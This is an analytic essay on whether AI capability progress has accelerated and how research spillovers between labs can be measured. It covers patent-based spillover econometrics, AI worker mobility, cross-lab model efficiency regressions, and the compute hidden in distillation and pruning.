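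Some speed-up probably happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with tight limits on resources, showed none. The date is less certain. Epoch AI's earlier fit put the break in April 2024, with a 90% interval that ended in August, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. That fit required the lines before and after the break to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump and may have fitted an earlier bend instead. Its interval for the size of the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times.

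A break of this kind could mean that research became more productive at many labs, or that one lab had an important idea that spread. It could also occur because a different lab took the lead. Suppose one lab scores 130 and gains 6 points a year, while another scores 122 and gains 14. After a year both score 136, and the second lab takes the lead. The slope of the frontier rises from 6 to 14 points a year, although neither lab has sped up.

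The lead does change hands often. In the non-reasoning series it passed from one company to another seven times in ten models, and in the reasoning series five times in thirteen. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 by less than a point, when the 90% interval around each of the top two scores was about 6 points wide. The leader can also depend on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. By November 2026 their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

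The 2024 break appears in OpenAI's own scores, so a change of leader doesn't explain it. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Five weeks later, OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, and the better one, o1-mini, scored more than 7 points higher.

In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each lab's best models separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and concluded that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, when their rate of progress about doubled. A rough calculation from Epoch's scores gives a similar result for Anthropic, whose best model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Nostalgebraist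 suggests that both speed-ups could have come from the same invention, large-scale training of models to reason, which the two labs adopted at different times. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR instead thinks that most of Anthropic's speed-up is probably due to AI doing AI research.

The frontier series can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because Anthropic's speed-up hardly shows in it. Epoch's line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, predicts a score of 165 or 166 for September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Anthropic was about 3 points behind the record in November 2025, so it could improve much faster for several months just by catching up. Diffusion would produce this pattern, but so would an improvement in the lab's own research, because the lab would still have to close the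 gap before it could move the frontier.

For 2024, the evidence favours an invention at one lab over a general rise in productivity, because a general rise should have shown up at Anthropic too. DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all released reasoning models by February 2025. However, a single invention raises each lab's level once, and the reasoning record kept rising at more than twice the old rate for almost two years, so labs must have kept finding improvements or putting more resources into the method. Epoch notes that labs also began using much more compute when models answer questions. Because C leaves out that compute, the gains from it would appear in the residual as better methods.

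There is also no good way to subtract the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and GPT-5 about three times as many, but its ranges are so wide that compute could have fallen by half between the two models or grown 24-fold. Epoch inferred the compute for two other record-holders, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, from benchmark scores. Calculating a residual from those estimates and the models' scores would be circular, because Epoch had to assume how efficient the labs' methods were to infer the compute.

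### Assuming that everyone shares the gains

Many models of the industry avoid the question of diffusion by assuming that better methods reach every developer. Fogelson and colleagues use this assumption to compare a frontier developer, which spends more on compute every year, with one on a fixed budget. If both start from C₀, then after t years:

frontier developer's effective compute = C₀ × (investment × methods × hardware)^t

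fixed-budget developer's effective compute = C₀ × (methods × hardware)^t

Each word in brackets stands for an annual growth factor. The factors for methods and hardware are the same in both lines, so the ratio between the developers depends only on investment. The ratio grows without limit, but the paper proves that the gap in performance eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. On some measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the frontier developer stays ahead.

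In the two-lab example, this assumption would mean that each lab absorbs all of the other's research at once. Both residuals would then be 0.6, the same as the industry's output of new ideas, so it wouldn't matter whose residual an analyst used. Fogelson and colleagues call the assumption a simplification. They acknowledge that a frontier company may keep its algorithms or data to itself, which could substantially slow progress for developers on fixed budgets. They argue that their long-run conclusion still holds as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely.

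That defence holds in the long run, but the delay can be considerable. If the frontier's methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, a developer with a fixed budget that gets the full benefit of both needs about 3.2 years to increase its effective compute 100-fold. It needs 5.2 years if it absorbs only half of the progress in methods, measured in logarithms, and almost 14 with hardware gains alone.

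## Evidence from company data on R&D spillovers and staff movement

Economists can't tell from residuals alone how much of others' research a company absorbs, so they also use data on what each company invents, what it sells and whom it hires. Their studies cover thousands of companies, but few of these develop AI, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to AI labs.

### Which companies can learn from each other

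In *Market Demand, Technological Opportunity and Research Spillovers on R&D Intensity and Productivity*, Jaffe (1984) found that companies do more research and get more patents per research dollar in fields where others do a lot of research. These companies' productivity also grows faster, even after allowing for the extra research and patents. Jaffe could not tell whether the faster productivity growth reflected a company's technology or its market.

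Studies of this kind need a measure of whose research is relevant to whom. The usual one, which Jaffe published in 1986, compares patents. The US patent office sorts patents into more than 400 technology classes, and the analyst calculates what share of a company's patents falls in each class. For companies i and j:

closeness = sum of (i's share × j's share) ÷ √(sum of i's squared shares × sum of j's squared shares)

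Two companies' closeness is 1 if they have the same mix of patents and 0 if they share no patent class. If company A has 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software, and company B has the reverse, their closeness is 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47. A's outside pool is the research stock of every other company, weighted by its closeness to A. If B has accumulated $10 billion of research, it adds $4.7 billion to A's pool, while a drug company with no patents in chips or software adds nothing.

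This formula assumes that companies learn nothing from patents in other classes, however similar the classes are. In their 2013 study, Bloom and colleagues added a version that treats two classes as close if the same companies often patent in both. Researchers could use it to settle Griliches's question about leather by checking whether leather companies patent more often in food or in textiles.

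### Separating lessons from lost sales

A company's research can also harm its rivals, because a better product takes customers from them. Bloom and colleagues therefore used two pools of other companies' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in product markets. They calculated market closeness in the same way as technological closeness, but from each company's sales by industry. They could estimate the two effects separately because some companies share a technology but sell to different customers, while others compete for the same customers with different technologies.

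Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state research tax credits to avoid mistaking the effects of a boom for spillovers. A more generous credit in one state makes research cheaper for companies with inventors there and has less effect on companies whose inventors work elsewhere. Growth in the pool that results from tax changes is less likely to reflect a boom.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the study from 705 American companies to 1,985 and moved the end of the data from 2001 to 2015. The table gives the percentage change that goes with a 1% increase in each kind of research. Productivity here means sales for a given amount of capital and number of employees.

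| | Ordinary estimate | Using tax changes |
|---|---|---|
| Technology pool → productivity | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Company's own research → productivity | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Technology pool → market value | 0.324 | 0.102 |
| Product rivals' research → market value | −0.086 | −0.085 |

The technology pool's estimated effect on productivity holds up when it is based on tax changes, but the estimated effect on market value falls by two-thirds. This suggests that much of the ordinary estimate for market value came from booms.

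### Private and social returns

Lucking and colleagues convert these effects into returns. The private return is what one more dollar of research adds to the company's own output, and the social return is what it adds to everyone's. With Y for sales and G for the stock of past research, the typical company has Y ÷ G = 2.345, so:

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

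The 0.231 is the effect of the technology pool when the equation leaves out product rivals. The earlier study by Bloom and colleagues put the private return at 20.7% and the social return at 55.0%. Using national data, Lucking and colleagues estimate that the social return changed little over time, from about 64% in 1985 to 61% in 2015.

About three-quarters of the private return comes from the second term in the bracket, which represents business taken from rivals and so adds nothing to total output. The ½ in that term reflects an assumption that half of a rival's lost value is lost output and half is lower prices. The formulas also treat all companies as identical, so the ratio of about four to one between the two returns is only rough.

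Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) object in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* that the standard method treats all knowledge that passes between companies as free, even though companies also sell knowledge, for example by licensing patents. When they included these sales, the gap between social and private returns shrank. According to a University of Groningen summary with the same title (2022), gains from this trade come to about 10% of the revenue of the listed American companies in the paper's sample.

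Lucking and colleagues argue that their approach can account for licensing. If a company pays the full value of what it learns, its market value doesn't rise, so the market-value estimate counts only the value the company gets without paying. They add that a productivity estimate also leaves out paid-for knowledge if it measures output as value added, which excludes payments to suppliers. But their own productivity estimate uses sales, so it probably counts some purchased knowledge as spillover.

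### What the gap means for one company's productivity

These estimates imply that if every company increased its research stock by 10%, a typical company would sell about 2.4% more with the same capital and employees. About 94% of that gain would come from other companies' research, so an analyst who credited all of it to the company's own research would overstate the effect of that research about 16-fold.

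This calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the estimates come from companies whose pools grew at different rates, not from a period when everyone expanded together. The figure of 0.015 for own research may also be too low, because a company's researchers are presumably counted among its employees, and the equation already accounts for employees' usual contribution to sales.

In the same data, when Lucking and colleagues leave the technology pool out of the equation, the apparent effect of a company's own research on productivity rises from 0.015 to 0.022, or by almost half. The theory predicts this upward bias when a company's research grows along with other companies' research, as it does here. A 10% larger technology pool goes with about 1.2% more research spending relative to sales, or 1.9% in the estimate that uses tax changes. Companies also spend more on research when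 their product rivals do.

### AI workers who change employer

Patents help to show who could learn from whom, but not how the knowledge travels. It can travel when people change jobs. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, followed AI workers through about 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023 from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles employment histories. They counted people as AI workers if their job title or description included a term such as "machine learning" or the name of a common AI software package. They found 1.2 million AI workers, about 0.2% of all workers in the data.

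Wang and colleagues mapped these workers' moves among more than 16,000 American companies. Most of the companies appear only as places that AI workers left. The productivity estimates cover 3,502 listed companies, of which 2,189 hired at least one AI worker from elsewhere. For each listed company, Wang and colleagues calculated an AI pool from the previous five years of hiring:

AI pool = sum over previous employers of (AI workers' share of that employer's staff × that employer's share of the company's AI hires)

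Suppose a company hires three AI workers from a lab where 20% of the staff work on AI and one from a bank where 1% do. Its pool is ¾ × 20% + ¼ × 1%, or about 15%. Hiring 300 from the lab and 100 from the bank would give the same pool, because the pool depends on where the hires come from, not how many there are.

The pool then goes into a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which sales depend on materials, capital, AI workers, other workers and the pool, each raised to a fixed power. The estimated power for the pool is 0.005, so a company with twice the pool sells about 0.35% more with the same other inputs.

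Wang and colleagues describe this as a contribution of about 0.5%, which is smaller than the 2% to 3% that earlier research found for traditional information technology (IT). Their headline result, that AI spillovers are two to three times larger than IT spillovers, comes from dividing each effect by the matching share of the workforce. IT workers make up about 2% of employees and AI workers about 0.2%, so the division gives 1 to 1.5 for IT and 2.5 for AI, a ratio of 1.7 to 2.5. The ratio is sensitive to the underlying estimates. When Wang and colleagues put both pools into one equation, the power is 0.002 for AI and 0.005 for other IT, and the same division makes the AI effect four times as large.

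### Flat and lean employers

The gains depended on what kind of company the AI workers came from. Wang and colleagues calculated one pool based on whether the previous employer was flat, with few layers of management, and another based on whether it was "lean", meaning that it developed products through quick prototypes and experiments. Adding either pool to the equation removed the effect of the original AI pool, so hires from companies without these traits seemed to bring little benefit. With both in the equation, only the flatness pool had an effect.

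Wang and colleagues suggest that AI knowledge depends heavily on context, and that people in flat and lean companies learn more of it because they do several kinds of work. In support, they find that AI workers from such companies list more job roles and get larger pay rises when they move. The companies that hire them also obtain trademarks and patents faster.

The measures of these traits are weak. Flatness is the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The result for flatness could therefore partly reflect company size, although Wang and colleagues contrast AI with traditional IT, where spillovers come mainly from large companies. Their summary statistics also give the flatness pool a maximum of 12, which is hard to reconcile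 with the definition. The keywords for lean companies include "validation", "verification" and "lab technician", which describe many jobs unrelated to start-up methods.

### Whether the hires caused the gains

A well-run company might sell more and also attract people from employers that do a lot of AI work, even if hiring them did not raise its sales. Lucking and colleagues reduce this kind of problem by comparing each company with itself over time. Wang and colleagues instead compare companies within broad industries, because a company's hiring sources change too little from year to year for the stricter comparison. In their results, a lasting difference in management quality could therefore look like a spillover.

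The pool is zero in about 86% of the yearly observations, so the estimate probably depends largely on the difference between companies that recruit AI workers and companies that don't. Since zero has no logarithm, Wang and colleagues add a small constant to every value, and the size of the estimate depends partly on that choice.

They try to isolate the causal effect in two ways. The first uses non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. States enforce these agreements to different degrees, which affects how easily a company can hire from each state. This method gives an estimate of 0.007, and the general pattern holds when they exclude companies in California, which bans such agreements. But the calculation weights each state by the number of the company's AI hires who came from it, so it still depends partly on the company's own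 choices.

The second uses the AI pools of the companies that the workers came from, assuming that those companies' hiring has no direct effect on the new employer's sales. That is doubtful if knowledge spreads through hiring, because a worker could learn something from a colleague who had just arrived from a third company and then take it to the next job. The estimates are also unstable. The effect of flatness rises from 0.007 to 0.077 with this method, and Wang and colleagues interpret only the signs of such results.

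Another check covers companies with no AI hires, where neither method should find any link with sales. Neither finds a statistically significant one. However, the second method's estimate is 0.277 for these companies, compared with 0.039 for companies with AI hires. The larger estimate falls short of significance only because it is very imprecise.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive causal evidence is hard to get from such data. Their study provides good evidence that companies that hire from AI-intensive employers tend to sell more, but only weak evidence that the hiring causes the higher sales.

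### Researchers who move between AI labs

What an AI lab pays a researcher gives some idea of how much it expects them to contribute. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025. That October, Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Wang and colleagues take the cuts as a sign that talented staff don't automatically make a company more capable, although companies cut jobs for many reasons.

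Less famous researchers also earn more at the labs with the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Epoch guesses that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

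Researchers also move to labs with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But the labs with the most compute often recruit from other labs and from universities. If they gain more knowledge this way than they lose, hiring raises the leader's residual more than the follower's, which is the reverse of what happened in the two-lab example. A count of moves wouldn't show which labs gain more knowledge than they lose, because one senior researcher may know more than ten new graduates.

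The law probably makes such moves easier for some labs than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where a researcher can join a competitor without waiting out a non-compete period. Trade-secret law still protects code and documents, but it is much harder to stop researchers from using what they remember about failed experiments, and that knowledge could save a new employer a lot of compute.

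### One hire in the accounts

Staff moves like these complicate growth accounting. In a hypothetical example, a lab's 100 researchers add 0.3 a year to the logarithm of its efficiency. The lab then hires one person from a rival who knows how to train a model of the same quality with a sixth less compute. This multiplies the lab's efficiency by 1.2, which adds another 0.18 to the logarithm, so the residual for the year is 0.48.

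The accounts show 1% more staff and 60% more progress, so progress per researcher rises by 59%, although the original 100 people are no better at research than before. A year later the method is no longer new to the lab, so growth returns to about 0.3 and the researchers appear to have become much less productive.

The analyst could measure research effort by pay instead. Suppose the 100 researchers earn $1 million each and the new one earns $100 million. Effort then doubles and progress per dollar falls by 20%, even though the same hire makes the lab's research look much more productive by the other measure.

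Pay also affects whether the gain counts as a spillover. If the $100 million is the full value of what the researcher brings, the lab has bought the knowledge, as other companies buy a licence. But the money goes to the researcher, not to the lab that paid for the original experiments. Whether or not the gain counts as a spillover, all of it appears in the hiring lab's residual.

### Applying the results to AI labs

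Leaving out the outside pool of research probably biases estimates for AI labs too. The size of that bias would be hard to estimate, because the methods used on company data would work poorly with so few labs.

Lucking and colleagues had about 27,500 observations for their productivity estimate, from companies that differed widely in what they patented and sold. The leading AI labs all train large language models. If the closeness between every pair of labs were 1, each lab's pool would be:

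pool for one lab = research of the whole industry − research of that lab

The pools would then differ within any one year only because the labs' own research differs, which is a form of the reflection problem. Patents also might not capture the true distances between labs, since a lab can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

It would be just as hard to separate what a lab learns from its rivals' research from the sales it loses to them. Among the companies that Lucking and colleagues studied, the technology pool and the product pool had a correlation of 0.43. The correlation would be much higher for the leading AI labs, which use similar technology and sell similar products. Tax changes would also help less, because a new research credit in California would lower costs at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

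Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller companies' research benefits others less, because they work in technological niches. That may not hold for AI, where a small lab often works on the same kind of model as a large one and may publish its methods.

Inputs are also harder to observe for AI labs. The company studies use research spending from published accounts, but many AI labs keep their research budgets and the compute they use for experiments private. Even a listed company's accounts may be too broad. Alphabet's sales come mostly from advertising, so they are a poor measure of the quality of Google DeepMind's research.

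The biggest difference is in the outcome being measured. If a lab's training method leaks to a competitor, the competitor's models improve and the inventor may lose customers, but the inventor's own method works as well as before. Any such loss would appear in a study of sales but not in a study of effective compute. The four-to-one ratio of social to private returns has no direct equivalent for AI capability, because most of the private return in that ratio was business taken from rivals.

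Market value is a particularly poor proxy for capability during a boom. Lucking and colleagues found that the technology pool's effect on market value was 48% larger from 1995 to 2004, around the dot-com boom, than in the late 1980s. The pool's effect on productivity was about 10% larger in the first half of that period and no larger in the second.

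## Evidence from comparing models built by different labs

There are few leading AI labs, but they and their smaller competitors have released hundreds of models. Comparing those models can show whether some developers get more capability out of their compute than others, and whether all developers become more efficient at the same time. Mertens and colleagues made this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

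### The data and the equation

Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which tested open-weight models under uniform conditions. Mertens and colleagues added closed models and some large open ones from other sources. Their measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after a correction for guessing. They calculate training compute as:

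C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. The study then fits this equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + b × log C + period effect + company effect + model effect

The logarithm is base 10. The three periods each last nine to twelve months. Ten major developers each have a company effect, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models. The model effect is the residual.

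The formula given earlier, in which b is the compute coefficient, converts these effects into compute factors. Shared progress from the first period to the last corresponds to a factor of 7.5. The table gives the company effects as compute factors relative to the group of small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they ignore the uncertainty in b.

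| Developer | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1–23 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2–19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 2–22 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37–99 |
| Nvidia | 62 | 41–92 |

The study cannot establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are more or less efficient than a small developer, because these closed labs have few models in the data and outsiders have to guess how much compute those models took.

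Efficiency also varies within each company. Even with compute, period and company held constant, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and differences in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) may explain the gap.

They also divide the variation in scores among the terms of the equation by adding the terms in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample. Company effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on which models the sample includes, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%.

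### How much compute explains at the frontier

The study attributes 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of company adds 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its time, which subtracts 1.3.

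OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study's figure is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, so Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without the 16 models that depend on that site. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, whose score of 73.2% is 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds. Compute still appears to explain most of that difference, 1.5 of the 1.8.

However, that result seems to depend on an overestimate of DeepSeek V3's compute. The study uses 10^25.8 operations, the figure the formula gives for all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting only those reduces its compute 18-fold, to about four times that of Llama 2 70B. With the same value of b, compute would then explain about 0.5 of the 1.8, and better methods would explain the rest. The correction would also raise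 DeepSeek's company effect, which is the lowest of the ten.

Frontier labs greatly increased their training compute in these years, but the claim that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of frontier performance depends on one website's estimate for a closed model. The check meant to support that claim probably doesn't support it.

### Progress shared by whom

The 7.5-fold figure for shared progress describes the average developer in the sample. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten major developers, so that average mostly reflects small ones. Mertens and colleagues also publish coefficients for the major developers alone, from which one can calculate their shared progress in the same way:

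10^(0.307 ÷ 0.885) = 2.2

| Sample | Models | b | Period effect | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 | 3.6–16 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 | 0.7–7 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 | 0.3–12 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 | 4–700 |

The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress was about 3.5-fold a year for all developers and 1.6-fold a year for the major ones. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no progress, but its range also extends almost to 7.5. Data on 122 models aren't enough to determine whether the major developers' shared progress was slower than everyone else's.

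If it was slower, the most natural explanation is that small developers were catching up. Much of the 7.5-fold gain would then come from the spread of methods that the major labs already had, and an analyst who used it to measure how fast frontier labs discover new methods would overestimate that rate. A change in the kinds of model that small developers chose to upload could have the same effect.

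The 51-fold figure for larger models depends heavily on how score improvements are converted into compute. Among these models, ten times more compute is associated with a much smaller improvement in score, so any given improvement corresponds to more compute. If b were 0.885, as it is for the major developers together, the same period effect would correspond to an 8-fold increase in compute. Errors in the compute estimates would lower b by weakening the measured relation between compute and scores. The larger models include the closed ones, for which these estimates are worst.

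The timing of the measured progress is also odd. In the full sample, the effects for the second and third periods are 0.702 and 0.692, which means all the measured progress came between the first period and the second. Methods probably didn't stop improving in mid-2024, so the period effects must also reflect which models people happened to release and upload.

### Whether "shared" means outside research

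Shared progress does not measure what a lab gets from outside, and the company effect does not measure what the lab's own research produces. A simple example shows why. Two labs use the same compute for three years, and the table gives the natural logarithm of each lab's efficiency.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Follower | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The equation would give shared progress of 0.4 a year and a company effect of 0.4 in the leader's favour. These estimates fit a history in which the leader invents everything and the follower copies it a year later, so the follower's own research contributes nothing. They also fit a history in which the labs never learn from each other and the leader started a year earlier, so all of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

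The size of the company effect depends on how fast ideas spread. If the follower copied the leader's methods within weeks, the company effect would almost vanish and nearly all the gains would appear in the equation as shared progress, even though one lab did all the research.

A company effect that stays fixed for the whole period also can't capture a secret method spreading to other labs. Suppose the leader starts with one secret method worth 0.6, and the follower learns half of it in the second year and the rest in the third. The leader makes no progress and the follower gains 0.6, but the equation estimates a constant advantage of 0.3 for the leader and shared progress of 0.3. The model effects absorb the difference, so the leader's first model looks unusually efficient and its last one unusually inefficient. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that model effects pick up changes in a company's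 advantage, but they had too few models per company to estimate those changes separately. Part of the 41-fold spread within companies may therefore come from ideas moving between companies.

The reference group is a further problem, because many developers on the Hugging Face leaderboard fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained. The study traces 770 of the leaderboard's models to 211 base models, so at least 559 are adapted versions. If the study credits an adapted model to whoever adapted it, many of the small developers' models already contain a large lab's methods. Meta's compute factor of 4.8 would then partly compare Meta with developers using Meta's own models. And when Meta or Alibaba released a better base model, the small developers' scores would rise, and the equation would count that as shared progress.

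The company effects show that methods had not fully equalised across developers. Mertens and colleagues reasonably conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But an advantage can last for reasons other than secrecy, as the two most efficient developers show.

### What Microsoft's models learned from OpenAI's

Mertens and colleagues say a company effect can include "teacher models". These are the stronger models in distillation, and their compute does not count towards C. Microsoft's best-known open models from these years, the Phi family, relied on teachers from OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor.

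*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of them, a small programming model. To train it, Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write almost a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Microsoft also used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 samples of existing code for educational value, then trained a filter on those ratings to sort the rest. Fine-tuning on the exercises raised the model's score on a standard programming test from 29% to 51%.

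For the next model, phi-1.5, about 80% of the training tokens came from newly generated synthetic text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) also trained a version with the same design on filtered web data alone. It scored 17% on the programming test, compared with 34% for phi-1.5. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, it scored 31%, compared with 38% for phi-1.5 and 25% for guessing. The web-only version still beat other models of its size on tests of common sense, so Microsoft's selection of web pages helped as well. But that selection followed the earlier filtering technique, which had used GPT-4's ratings.

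Microsoft researchers Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* that previous Phi models largely distil GPT-4's capabilities. They argue that phi-4 goes further because it beats its teacher, GPT-4o, by 56% to 51% on graduate-level science questions and by 80% to 75% on competition mathematics. A model that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to do that. But on MMLU-Pro, the test used to estimate the company effects, phi-4 scored 70% and GPT-4o 73%. Phi-4 also depended heavily on other models' output. Synthetic text made up 40% of its training tokens, and a later stage of training used answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft continued the practice after the study's sample ends, using OpenAI's o3-mini as a teacher for Phi-4-reasoning (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 2025).

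The omitted compute is large. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 280 times as large. The study counts none of GPT-4's compute toward the Phi models, though counting all of it would be wrong because OpenAI trained GPT-4 for many other uses.

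Microsoft's own research clearly mattered too. Its staff worked out which topics to cover and how to vary the generated text, and they withheld some details of the first model's synthetic data as proprietary. The share of the 61-fold advantage that came from this research is unknown. To measure it, Microsoft would have to train a Phi model on the same compute without help from any other model, and even the web-only phi-1.5 doesn't quite meet that condition.

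### What Nvidia's small model inherited

Mertens and colleagues use an Nvidia model, Minitron 4B, to show how far efficiency has improved. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro with 10^23.1 operations of training compute. Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as much. They attribute this saving about equally to shared progress and to the change of company from Google to Nvidia.

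But Nvidia made Minitron 4B from an existing model, Nemotron-4 15B. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe removing the larger model's least important parts and retraining the rest to imitate the original. The retraining used 94 billion tokens. With 4.2 billion parameters, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 10^21.4, so the study evidently counted only the retraining.

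The original model had 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^23 operations, six times the compute of Flan-UL2. The compute needed for this score therefore rose 6-fold if the original model's training is included, but fell 50-fold if it is left out.

Which answer is right depends on the purpose. The 50-fold saving applies to a lab that already has the large model and only needs to produce the small one. The benefit is much smaller for a lab that has to train both. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that training three models from scratch, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, takes 1.8 times as much compute as producing the same family with pruning.

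They also measured how much a model gains from being derived from an existing one. A 4-billion-parameter model that started from random values scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. With the same compute, a pruned model that learned from the original model scored 38%, and one that Nvidia had pruned in two steps scored 42%.

In this case the missing compute was Nvidia's own, so the company effect includes an uncounted input but no spillover. If a lab prunes another lab's model, the company effect can include both. For example, Nvidia has published a guide to turning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into a 4-billion-parameter Minitron. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper about compressing a Polish language model, lists the guide among its references. The compute omitted for the 4-billion-parameter model would include the compute Meta used to train Llama.

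Microsoft's and Nvidia's advantages also depend on the size of their models. Microsoft is 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample, but only 1.3 times as efficient among the major developers' larger models. Nvidia appears to be the reference company for these larger models, which would make every other developer at least 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. The gap is probably this large because Nvidia has very few models in this group and they are unusual. A company effect that varies this much with model size doesn't measure a general ability to do good research.

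### The study's checks

Most of the robustness checks by Mertens and colleagues vary the form of the equation. Their estimates of company effects stay similar when they replace the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend. This check matters because a company that released most of its models late might otherwise get credit for progress everyone made. The estimates also change little when they alter the shape of the curve relating compute to scores, or when they add IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the list of major developers.

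They also tested whether the benefit of extra compute changed over time, as it would if newer methods worked best at large scale. In this version b starts at 0.64 and is 0.16 higher in the last period, but the difference is not statistically significant. The standard error is 0.19, so the test could easily have missed a large change.

On a test of competition mathematics, shared progress rises to 11-fold and the spread within companies to 186-fold. Some developers may have focused on mathematics.

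The main analysis leaves out reasoning models because the data don't include the compute they use to answer questions. When the ten available reasoning models are added, progress at the frontier appears to depend less on training compute. The study's estimates therefore describe the period before reasoning models became dominant at the frontier and may not apply to current labs.

None of these checks tests where a method came from. That would require adding a variable to the equation for what each lab could learn from the others, and neither this study nor the best-known comparison of labs' research inputs has one.

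### Four labs without a knowledge pool

That comparison is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. It covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu want to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress even if a lab had no more computing power for experiments. In their model, each lab's algorithms improve as follows:

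yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, and F is research effort, which combines compute for experiments with researchers' work. A higher φ means past progress does more to help the next improvement. λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. θ is a constant. Every term on the right-hand side describes only the lab itself.

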